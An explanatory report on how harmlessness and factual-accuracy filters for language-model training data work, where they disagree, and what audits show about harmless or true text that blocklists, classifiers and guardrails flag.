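# When factual accuracy and harmlessness filters disagree about the same training example

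## What do the two filters measure, and how can they disagree?

A large language model learns to produce text from examples, so developers screen those examples before training on them. A harmlessness filter is any rule or classifier that removes or marks text that appears toxic, dangerous or otherwise unsafe. An accuracy filter does the same for text whose claims appear false or unreliable. The two can disagree about the same passage. A harmlessness filter may flag a correct account of how an overdose damages the body, yet pass a polite article full of factual errors. Developers then have to decide which filter's result to follow.

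### Where filtering enters training

Developers train a model in stages and filter the data at each one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, much of it gathered from the web. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this stage takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. Nobody can read a corpus of that size, so developers filter it by machine before training starts, removing harmful text along with duplicates and private data.

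Fine-tuning comes next and uses a much smaller set of chosen examples, often questions with model answers. Because the set is smaller, developers can use slower screening methods, such as having a second language model act as a judge. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), researchers had such a judge discard a fifth of the examples in Tulu 3, an open collection of fine-tuning data. The judge discarded 44.3% of one subset that deals largely with harmful requests. It had a fixed quota to fill and also discarded about 15.5% of each of three sets of mathematics problems.

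Preference training fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labeled as better. These labels act as the filter at this stage. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a typical set of criteria. Annotators rated answers on nine attributes, including safety and correctness, and also gave an overall preference between two answers. If one answer is safer and the other more accurate, a model trained on the overall preference is shown which answer was preferred, but not why.

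### How a harmlessness filter reaches a verdict

The simplest harmlessness filter is a word blocklist, which flags any sentence that contains a forbidden term. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran two such lists over web sentences that mention named people. The five most frequent matches for the list that targets hate speech included "slave" and "married to". That list therefore flags "Frederick Douglass was born a slave in Maryland" and any biographical sentence that contains "married to". Some developers also block whole web addresses this way. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining relies on simple rules like these, which remove only a small amount of text.

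A trained classifier scores text instead of checking it against a list. Developers train a small model on a few thousand or a few million examples that people have labelled as harmful or not, then remove text that scores above a chosen threshold. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, documented each step for an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one classifier for hate and another for "not safe for work" content, both on a public set of labelled internet comments, and scored web pages sentence by sentence. The classifiers removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content at a threshold of 0.4, and between 29.1% and 34.9% at 0.0004.

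The stricter setting generally gave a small test model better scores on standard benchmarks, but Soldaini and colleagues chose the looser one because the stricter one would have left them short of text. A sentence that scores 0.1 therefore stays in Dolma to keep the corpus large enough. Even the looser filter flags useful material. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited several filters and found that Dolma's was the only pretraining filter to flag a sentence of practical advice about a health condition. One annotator wanted to keep the sentence for the sake of people with the condition.

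The most flexible kind is a language model that applies a written harm policy. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that has GPT-4 Omni rate web pages as safe, "topical" or toxic in each of five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. The policy directs the model to consider intent, which a word list cannot detect. Topical pages discuss a harm without promoting it. Examples include an article on suicide prevention, which a keyword filter may flag for the term "self-harm", and a BBC Earth page on why some people believe the Earth is flat.

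Developers can also combine kinds of filter. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scored each document with both a language model and a trained classifier and kept the more alarming score, in order to miss as little unsafe text as possible. As a result, a false alarm from either one is enough to mark a document as unsafe.

These tools do not all measure the same thing. When Stranisci and Hardmeier compared two popular classifiers, only 35.8% of the sentences that one flagged were also flagged by the other. Soldaini and colleagues say that toxicity has no single definition, and that what counts as toxic depends on the task, the curators and the annotators' beliefs. "Unsafe" therefore always means unsafe according to a particular filter at a particular setting. How often people who read the text would judge the flags wrong is a separate question.

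### What developers say they do

Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the filtering they found into eight strategies. Three don't screen for harm directly: taking text only from reputable sources, as Google did when it trained BERT on Wikipedia and books; collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up; and keeping pages that resemble Wikipedia and similar examples of good writing. The other five do: toxicity classifiers (Qwen, Gemma, Dolma), word rules (Google's C4 corpus, Falcon), lists of banned sites (Falcon), human involvement (BLOOM, LaMDA) and the developer's own safety policy (Gemini, Llama 3). The largest group in their table is ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no strategy.

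None of the strategies in the table checks claims against evidence, though that proves little by itself, since the survey was about harm. The closest to an accuracy filter is the preference for reputable or Wikipedia-like text, which selects by source or style without checking the claims. That preference is also no substitute for a harmlessness filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier built a quality filter that used pages recommended on Reddit as its model of good text. It removed 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

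The survey's models are now several generations old, but developers' disclosures are still brief. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists the content Google's policies forbid, such as hate speech and instructions for dangerous acts. It gives little detail about the training data beyond "careful input data pre-processing" and the removal of certain personal and other sensitive information.

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which covers Reflection's first model with downloadable weights, describes quality filtering in more detail than safety filtering. Reflection started with 100.8 trillion tokens of English web text and ended with 6.7 trillion, and the report gives the share removed at each step. On safety, it says that automated filters removed "not safe for work" content and scrubbed sensitive personal data. It gives no threshold or removal rate for this filtering, and it leaves detectors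 for individual harms to future models. An outsider can work out how much English text Reflection dropped for being repetitive or badly written, but not how much it dropped for being unsafe or how much of that unsafe text was true.

Reflection gives more detail about the later stages. For fine-tuning, a model given the company's safety policy wrote several candidate answers to each request, and a judge model discarded those that complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model then rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and receives a score for each. Here another judge passed an answer if it answered a harmless request, or if it refused a harmful one or steered elsewhere. This score does not depend on whether the answer is correct. A separate exercise, about 3% of the reinforcement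 learning mix, covers correctness on factual questions.

The company also ranks safety above accuracy. It calls safety an "invariant" that nothing may override and places accuracy one tier below, among the "commitments" the model should always strive to uphold. This ranking covers how the finished model should behave, but it doesn't cover what a curator should do with a true but alarming web page in the pretraining corpus.

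### Four combinations of true, false, safe and unsafe

A passage that makes factual claims can be true or false, and a harmlessness filter can pass it or flag it, so there are four possible combinations.

| | The harmlessness filter passes it | The harmlessness filter flags it |
|---|---|---|
| **Its claims are true** | A school book explains that water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at the seaside. | *True but flagged:* a health leaflet warns that an overdose of paracetamol can destroy the liver days later, even if the patient feels better in between. |
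| **Its claims are false** | *Safe but false:* a friendly travel guide tells readers that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. | A post urges readers to drink bleach to cure an infection. |

A good accuracy filter and a harmlessness filter would both keep the school book and drop the bleach post. They would disagree about the leaflet and the travel guide.

"True but flagged" covers two situations. The filter flagged the leaflet because it reacted to the word "overdose", and a better filter would let it through. But a filter would be right to flag an accurate laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous virus. The protocol is dual-use knowledge, meaning accurate knowledge with both beneficial and dangerous uses, and even perfect accuracy and harmlessness filters would disagree about it. Better engineering can reduce the number of mistaken flags, but handling dual-use knowledge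 requires a decision about what a model ought to know.

The two filters can disagree because they measure different things. The accuracy filter measures whether a claim is true, which doesn't depend on who reads it. The harmlessness filter estimates the effects of a text, which depend on who reads it and why, and for training data also on what a model later does with what it learned. For example, an accurate description of how a scam works can help one reader avoid the scam and another run it.

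A blocklist shows how harmlessness filtering is independent of factual accuracy. It must treat "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism" alike, although the first is false and the second is true, because they differ only in the words "do not", which no blocklist forbids. A toxicity classifier uses more information, but little of the extra bears on truth. It learned from labels for rudeness, hate and sexual content, and a calm falsehood has none of the features associated with those labels.

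Written policies narrow the gap somewhat. Mendu and colleagues count the "malicious dissemination of health disinformation" as toxic, so a page of invented cures can fail their harm filter partly because it is false. But this covers only malicious falsehoods. The travel guide's mistake about the Great Wall is sincere and hurts nobody, so there is no reason for a harm policy to cover it. That leaves it to accuracy filters, which are much weaker than harm filters, so safe but false text tends to stay in the corpus.

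The curator's handling of the conflict cells can affect several properties of a trained model that everyday language tends to blur. Truthfulness is how often the model's statements match the facts. Honesty is whether those statements match what the model internally represents as true, and whether the model avoids misleading the user. A model that has absorbed the Great Wall myth and repeats it is honest but wrong. Calibration is how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Refusal means declining a request because answering it is judged harmful, whereas abstention means declining because the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

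Refusal and abstention can look identical to a user, since neither provides an answer, but developers train them separately. Reflection's judge for harmful requests rewards refusal. Its exercise for factual questions, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* if it answers and 0.5 if it abstains, so answering is the better choice only when *p* is above 0.5.

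## Can a filter tell whether a training document is true?

To check a claim, a filter has to compare it with evidence, and web pages rarely include that evidence. Curators of pretraining data therefore mostly rely on signals they can derive from the page alone. These signals require little computation but are only loosely related to whether the page is true.

### Quality scores

The most common signal of this kind is a quality score from a classifier trained to tell examples of good writing from random web pages. OpenAI filtered the web text for its 2020 model GPT-3 this way. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt that filter from OpenAI's description. Their good examples came from Wikipedia, books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to, and their random pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The classifier adds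 up a weight for each word or short phrase on a page and turns the total into a probability that the page belongs with the good examples. It sorted 91.7% of unseen texts correctly.

Such a score could work as an accuracy filter, even without checking any facts, if reliable authors tended to write more like Wikipedia than unreliable ones did. Gururangan and colleagues tested this on news. Using a published list of outlets rated for factual reliability, they scored about 9,900 articles from reliable outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twelve).

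The size of the difference matters more here than the p-value. The p-value comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the gap between the two sets at the score where they are furthest apart. With this many articles, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a gap of about two percentage points. So at any threshold, the filter would keep nearly the same share of unreliable articles as of reliable ones.

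The test is limited because the ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet also prints many true stories, which would make any difference harder to detect. News may also be an unusually hard case, since unreliable outlets copy the style of reliable ones. But the rest of the study suggests that the score mostly reflects topic and style. Among 10,000 opinion pieces from American school newspapers, pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered a score by about 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. These effects would put a nurse's accurate account of her own night shift at a large disadvantage to a long, false article about an election.

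Newer quality classifiers use better examples. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that has dominated since 2024. A large language model rates a sample of pages for educational value, a small classifier learns to reproduce the ratings, and the curator keeps every page above a threshold. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the open corpus that set the pattern, match those trained on the next-best open corpus on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with about an eighth of the training text. This filtering helps models learn what exams test, but a well-organized lesson on a discredited theory could still earn a high rating for educational value. The same weakness is more obvious in an older method, which keeps text that a small model trained on Wikipedia can easily predict. Idahl and colleagues note that "fluent nonsense scores well" on it.

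### A correctness label for 23.6 billion pages

*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an accuracy filter. It labeled 23.6 billion English web pages, or 24 trillion tokens, in twelve categories, including subject, type of page, depth of reasoning and "technical correctness".

Running a large model on every page would have cost too much, so Hojel and colleagues used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), label 104.6 million pages, then fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters on a sample of those labels. The small model is about 50 times faster, partly because it doesn't need the long instructions and partly because it outputs a short code instead of an explanation. Labeling the whole corpus still took about 90,000 GPU-hours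 (hours of work by one AI chip). When a page was longer than 30,000 characters, the models received only its beginning, its end and a random stretch from the middle, so a mistake anywhere else could not affect the label.

The *Essential-Web* dataset card defines the possible labels, apart from a code for abstaining:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Technically flawed | Significant errors undermine the content |
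| Partially correct | Some of it is correct, but it has flaws, omissions or errors |
| Mostly correct | Minor flaws or incomplete explanations |
| Highly correct | Precise definitions and clear explanations |
| Exceptionally correct | Formal proofs and flawless content |
| Not applicable or indeterminate | No technical content, or too little context |

This scale mixes truth with sophistication. "The library closes at six" may be true, but it contains no definitions or proofs, so it can't reach the top of the scale. The last label also lets many ordinary falsehoods through. A labeler could reasonably mark the travel guide with the Great Wall myth "not applicable" because it has little technical content.

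Hojel and colleagues do not report how many pages received each label. They do report how well the labels agree with those of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their measure is a variant of Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of pages on which two labelers agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A labeler may give a page two labels, and one label in common counts as agreement.

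The small model agreed with the stronger models on correctness 94% of the time on 871 pages chosen to favor science and technology, but chance alone would have produced 78% agreement, and κ was 0.75. Chance agreement was probably that high because most pages fall under the same few labels or because labelers often gave a page two labels. In both cases, the label separates pages less finely than six values would allow.

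The large model did worse than the small one that learned from it, with a κ for correctness of 0.51 on the same pages, the lowest of its twelve categories. Raw agreement was also lower, at 77% compared with 94% for the small model, so the difference isn't just a result of how κ is calculated. Perhaps training on so many labels averaged out the large model's inconsistencies, which would make the small model more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

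Nobody compared the correctness labels with human judgments, which might have settled the question. Hojel and colleagues asked six people to label 1,150 pages, but only in four other categories: subject, page type, depth of reasoning and educational level. Each person agreed more with two strong language models than with the other people. That is a fair argument for using models as the reference for whether a page is a tutorial. It's a weaker argument for using them as the reference for correctness, because models trained on much the same web text may share the same mistakes.

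A label of "highly correct" means that a small model predicts a larger one would rate the page highly correct after reading it without looking anything up. Labelling this way can catch errors that show on the page, such as a sum that doesn't add up, a misused term or a contradiction of something widely known. It's much less likely to catch a wrong dose in an otherwise careful leaflet or an invented trial result, since finding those requires a source.

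Training results don't yet show how useful the correctness label is either. Hojel and colleagues built a medical corpus from pages with relevant subjects, suitable document types, some reasoning and one of the top two correctness labels. A small model scored 29.5% on the medical parts of MMLU after a final stretch of training on this corpus, compared with 31.0% after training on DCLM-baseline, a general web corpus. On MedQA, a test based on American medical licensing exams, the model did better with the medical corpus, scoring 28.1% compared with 25.9%.

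The MMLU score rose more, to 39.2%, when they also applied DCLM's own quality classifier, which developers had trained to recognize instructions with answers and posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the correctness label, because it was only one of several conditions. But on this exam, adding a classifier for explanatory style helped more than the whole set of conditions that included correctness.

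### Checking one claim at a time

A curator who wants to test truth itself has to bring in a source. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) uses a procedure that works for short texts. Take this passage:

*Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes. She named polonium after her husband, and they spent their honeymoon cycling.*

1. A language model splits the sentences into claims that can each be true or false alone, replacing words like "she" where necessary. This passage yields four: Curie was born in Warsaw; Curie won two Nobel Prizes; Curie named polonium after her husband; Curie and her husband spent their honeymoon cycling.
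2. A second model receives each claim together with a trusted document, such as an encyclopedia article on Curie, and estimates the probability that the document supports the claim. Anything above 50% counts as supported. The first two claims pass. The third fails, because the article says she named polonium after Poland. The fourth is true, but it also fails if the article doesn't mention the honeymoon.
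3. A third model joins the surviving claims into new text: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes."

Each step can go wrong. The researchers tested their checking model on about 3,000 claims that people had labeled, and it was right 83.1% of the time. GPT-4o, which is much slower and more expensive, was right 84.3% of the time. Rejoining the claims can also introduce errors. When the researchers rechecked a set of rebuilt biographies, every claim should have passed, but only 94.4% did in one model's text and 92.7% in another's.

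The main obstacle for pretraining is the amount of compute needed. Before any fine-tuning, one of the study's models produced biographies with an average of 63 claims each. If the pages in Essential-Web held about as many, the full dataset would require roughly 1.5 trillion checks. If each check took as much compute as one pass of Essential-Web's small labeler, the total would be between five and six million GPU-hours, not counting any splitting or rejoining.

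Someone would also have to find a trusted source for every page. The researchers avoided this by choosing subjects that already had Wikipedia text to check against. A web page about a local flood or a new drug may have no comparable source. So the method suits small fine-tuning sets on well-documented subjects. The study's largest set covered 7,207 people.

### Filtering by what the model already believes

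Even when a curator can check every claim, removing the unsupported ones may not be the best way to get a truthful model. The same study compared ways of choosing fine-tuning data for three open models of about seven billion parameters (Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2). The models wrote biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms.

The researchers trained each model either on text from Wikipedia or on the model's own answers, from which they removed claims using one of two filters. The external filter checked claims against a source. The internal filter was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the numbers a model computes while processing it. The researchers treat the probe's output as a measure of what the model believes. They trained each probe on the external filter's results for 151 to 250 separate subjects, so this method also needs some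 trusted documents, though far fewer than the external filter does.

Because answer length affects accuracy, they kept the number of claims per example the same under every method. They then asked the fine-tuned models about new subjects and measured the share of claims that the reference documents supported.

The externally filtered data contained only supported claims, by definition. The data that Mistral's internal filter kept was less accurate by the same standard. The documents supported 85.6% of its claims in biographies, 84.2% in plot summaries and 79.8% in medical explanations. Yet Mistral gave more accurate answers after training on this data.

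| Fine-tuning data for Mistral | Supported claims in biographies | In plot summaries | In medical explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Own answers, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Own answers, external filter | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Own answers, internal filter | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

The internal filter outperformed the external one for all three models on all three tasks, by 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points. The smallest margin, for Llama 2 on plot summaries, is effectively a tie. The researchers attribute the result to Wikipedia containing many facts the models never learned, since training on unfamiliar facts can teach a model to state things it hasn't learned. Consistent with this explanation, the internal filter generally helped most with subjects that appear rarely in a large public sample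 of pretraining text.

Some of the "unsupported" claims in the training data were true, so the gap in accuracy between the two sets is probably smaller than it looks. For example, only the internal filter accepted "Von Raumer died", which must be true because the geologist was born in the eighteenth century. Other claims that only this filter accepted were plainly false, such as one that George Washington's mother remarried.

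The first of those examples points to a bigger concern about vagueness. After training with the internal filter, Mistral wrote biographies with about 10 claims instead of 63 and declined 29.3% of requests, up from 1.2%. The external filter had nearly the same effect on both figures, so shorter biographies and more refusals can't explain the difference between the two filters. But the internal filter also tended to keep shorter and less detailed claims, and a vague claim is easier to support. One of the resulting biographies consisted of the sentence "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence."

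The advantage also disappeared on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. Mistral's answers were right 72.9% of the time with the external filter and 71.0% with the internal one, a smaller difference than the variation between repeated runs. Training on the reference answers themselves lowered Mistral's score from 68.3% to 44.2%.

In these experiments, the internal filter helped produce models that make fewer false statements, but it's a poor tool for curators who want to remove false text. If a model has absorbed a popular myth from its pretraining data, a probe of its beliefs may well let the myth through. A probe can also reject true claims. Llama 2's probe rejected every claim in the biographies taken from Wikipedia.

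### Counting the conflicts

Measuring how much text is true but flagged, or safe but false, requires a corpus with both a correctness label and a safety label on each document. Essential-Web has no safety category, but its dataset card lists two rough substitutes for each page: a signal for potentially offensive words and a score from a list of blocked websites. Anyone could compare these with the correctness labels. However, Hojel and colleagues dropped pages containing more than ten words on the offensive list before they labeled the rest, except pages that resembled mathematics or code. Many of the pages that a blocklist would flag most strongly are therefore missing.

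The propella-1 project, by contrast, labels documents for safety but not for factual correctness. Idahl and colleagues trained small models to label documents on 18 properties and released labels for more than three billion documents. One property is content safety, which has five levels. The property nearest to factual correctness is "content quality", which covers writing and presentation. The commercial models that supplied the training labels also acted as a harmlessness filter, sometimes refusing to process problematic documents, so people had to label a small number by hand.

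Neither project has directly measured how large the two conflict cells are. Other corpora may be better suited to the task. Idahl and colleagues mention DataMan, for example, which rates 447 billion tokens of text on 14 quality criteria.

A first estimate would take little compute. The largest propella-1 model can label a million documents in about ten GPU-hours, so a researcher could add safety labels to a sample of Essential-Web in an afternoon. The correctness labels would be the weak point, because nobody has compared them with human judgments or outside sources.

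## How often do harmlessness filters flag text that people would keep?

Several teams have looked at text that harmlessness filters flag and judged how much of it should have been kept. Their results depend heavily on the filter, the kind of text and who judges it. Nobody has done the harder task of counting the true but flagged text in a whole corpus.

### The C4 blocklist

Google built its C4 corpus from one month of Common Crawl and deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. The list included "sex", and its compilers had meant it to keep words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the blocklist in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) to find out what the blocklist had removed.

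The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million, removing about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. Long pages are more likely to be deleted because one listed word is enough to delete a page, and a long page has more chances to contain one.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. Some of the remaining 69% may still be harmful, because the list also contains slurs, and a page about politics can be hateful.

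The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity, so the researchers read a small sample of deleted pages containing "lesbian" or "gay". About 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were not offensive or sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Losing those pages is a real loss, but most of the sampled pages were the kind of material the list targets.

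### Dialect, slang and old newspapers

The blocklist also removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model based on 60 million tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) later checked the dialect model. Three native speakers of the dialect, which the team calls African American Language, read 1,054 texts from C4 that the model had labeled as examples of it. They recognized features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts that the model gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Much of the text behind the 42% figure may therefore be spam. Still, the blocklist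 lowered the frequency of every grammatical feature of the dialect that the team tracked, such as "He be driving", which suggests that it removed real speakers' writing too.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters, some of which screen for language or writing quality instead of toxicity. They compared web pages that the dialect model confidently labeled African American Language with an equal number it confidently labeled mainstream White English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American Language pages lower average scores, which puts those pages at greater risk of removal. The averages don't show how many pages would be removed, because that depends on the threshold a curator chooses. The test also relies on the dialect model's most confident labels, which the native speakers had rejected more than half the time.

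Another of their tests compared transcripts of natural speech by African American speakers with hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the transcripts higher scores than the lyrics and tweets, so the vocabulary of lyrics and social media probably accounts for some of the low scores. The team had no matching transcripts of White speakers, so the test can't show how much the grammar contributes.

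A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless text that it flags, and it's easier to measure on text that people have already judged harmless. *SLAyiNG* (2025) measured it on such text, using examples of queer slang. The hate-speech classifier used for the Dolma corpus flagged 7.81% of the examples, and a version of HateBERT, another hate-speech classifier, flagged 31.16%. Examples with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but other slang terms sometimes scored just as high. The test used a threshold of 0.5. Dolma's curators used 0.4, at which the same classifier would flag at least as many examples.

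*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem in public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A classifier trained on modern web text gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". In one newspaper collection, the word "bitch" always meant a female dog or another animal.

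The team also tried language models as judges and found them very sensitive to any description of a violent event. The team reports no false-positive rate, but an accurate account of a battle can hardly avoid describing violence. Digitized historical text is much scarcer than web text, so curators have a harder time replacing what a filter removes.

### Seven systems and the same sentences

Stranisci and Hardmeier, who had surveyed developers' filtering strategies, ran a broader audit with three colleagues in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They extracted sentences that mention a gender or a place of origin from 102,727 English pages in a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They then ran the sentences through four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen requests and answers once a chatbot is in use.

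Two of the filters, Hatebase and the C4 blocklist, are word lists. Hatebase contains mainly racist and misogynist slurs, and the audit calls the C4 blocklist "Shutterstock". The other two filters are Dolma's classifier and a HateBERT classifier trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. The guardrails are Meta's Llama-Guard, the research model MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard can also label a sentence "controversial", which the researchers counted as unsafe.

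Cohen's kappa measures how far two systems agree beyond chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well (0.604), but Llama-Guard reached only 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard both agreed more with the C4 blocklist (0.498 and 0.504, respectively) than with Llama-Guard. So a modern guardrail with eight billion parameters can agree more with a crude word list than with another guardrail of the same size. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

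The systems also flagged some groups more than others:

| Share of sentences flagged | Men | Women | Cisgender | Transgender | Central America | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| Shutterstock (C4 blocklist) | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% | 46.4% |
| Dolma | 23.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% | 29.0% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
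| Llama-Guard | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% | 6.5% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% | 37.9% |

According to the researchers, these rates come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Ordinary sentences that passed every filter are missing, so the rates don't measure the chance that a system will flag an ordinary sentence about a woman or a Western European. The researchers' description of the sample can't be complete, however. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%.

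The rates also don't show that the flags were wrong. The C4 blocklist contains mostly sexual vocabulary, and it matched nearly all the Central American sentences. If many of those sentences came from pornographic advertising, flagging them would be correct. The audit doesn't control for what the sentences are about, so people would have to read them to judge the flags.

Two linguistics undergraduates reviewed 500 sentences. They decided whether they would remove each one and had the option to describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged.

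One of the 500 is the health advice that only Dolma's filter, out of the four, had flagged. It describes how an examiner scrapes a little rough skin off a wart to expose the tiny blood clots inside. This is accurate, since doctors look for clotted vessels to tell a wart from a callus. Among the guardrails, Llama-Guard and MD-Judge passed the sentence, but Qwen3Guard labeled it controversial under "Unethical Acts".

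An annotator wanted to keep the sentence, which contains no insult, threat or dangerous instruction. Dolma's filter was clearly wrong to flag it, and a better classifier could avoid the mistake. For now, whether a model learns from such a sentence depends on which filter its developer chose.

### What the 88.5% figure can support

The researchers chose the 500 sentences to include extra cases on which filters and guardrails disagreed. A flag is more likely to be doubtful when other systems don't share it, so this choice can raise the share of flagged sentences that people would keep. Suppose, hypothetically, that people would keep 95% of disputed sentences, which only some systems flag, and 40% of those that all systems flag. If 90% of the flagged sentences in a sample are disputed, people would keep 89.5% of them. If the same filters are used on a corpus where only half of the flagged sentences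 are disputed, people would keep 67.5%.

The two annotators gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but they would often have agreed by chance because both wanted to keep most sentences. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. If they removed sentences at about the same rate, these figures imply that each removed about 83 of the 500 and that about 46 of those were the same. On that assumption, the annotators would remove 9% of the sample if both had to agree, and 24% if either could remove a sentence alone. The researchers describe the annotation as a first pass.

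Nobody checked whether the sentences were true. The annotators weighed one harm against another, and their reasons for keeping text often had little to do with accuracy. The most common reason, given for 76 sentences, was that removal would lose practical information. They wanted to keep another 54 as political viewpoints. One was the claim that the Democratic Party is using asylum as a pretext to bring in voters. All three guardrails flagged it, and an accuracy filter might well have rejected it too. The annotators would also have kept an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, because one of them thought sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented.

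In this sample, true sentences that people would keep make up at most 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The share may be far lower, because some of the kept sentences are false or make no factual claim. The 88.5% is not an error rate for a corpus. It also doesn't cover dual-use knowledge, which a person may want to remove even though it is accurate. Sentences picked for mentioning gender or origin are unlikely to contain much of that knowledge.

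### Text about a harm and text that does harm

The people who judged these flags often had to separate writing about a harm from writing that causes it. Mendu and colleagues built their filter around this distinction, with "topical" pages that discuss a harm and "toxic" pages that promote it. They applied their GPT-4 Omni prompt to a million pages from each of three corpora:

| Corpus | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
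|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

In C4 and FineWeb, which their curators have already filtered, topical pages outnumber toxic ones by about three to one. The researchers attribute this partly to quality filters, which remove shopping sites, leaving a larger share of news, health and law. A filter that flagged every page on a harmful subject would be wrong a little less than half the time on raw Common Crawl, but about three-quarters of the time on C4 and FineWeb.

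The researchers tested the prompt on 491 pages that two in-house experts had labeled. They measured precision, the share of flagged pages that are toxic, and recall, the share of toxic pages that the system flags. The prompt had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scoring service, had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51.

The prompt did worse on particular harms. Its precision was 0.59 for self-harm, although the set contained only 12 toxic self-harm pages. These figures imply that it flagged 17 pages, 10 of them correctly. For hate and violence, its precision was 0.73 and its recall 0.61. Mendu and colleagues attribute these scores to "reporting" pages, which describe a hateful or violent incident without endorsing it.

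HarmFormer, a smaller classifier trained on the prompt's labels, has the same weakness. Its precision for hate and violence was 0.59, and most of its false positives were reporting pages. So even a system designed to keep accurate journalism about an attack may flag it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

About a third of the 491 test pages were toxic, a far higher share than on the web. This matters because a filter's precision also depends on how common harmful text is. In an invented example, 1% of 1,000,000 documents are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

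- The filter flags 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful documents.
- It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless documents.
- In total it flags 58,500 documents, of which 9,000, or about 15%, are harmful.

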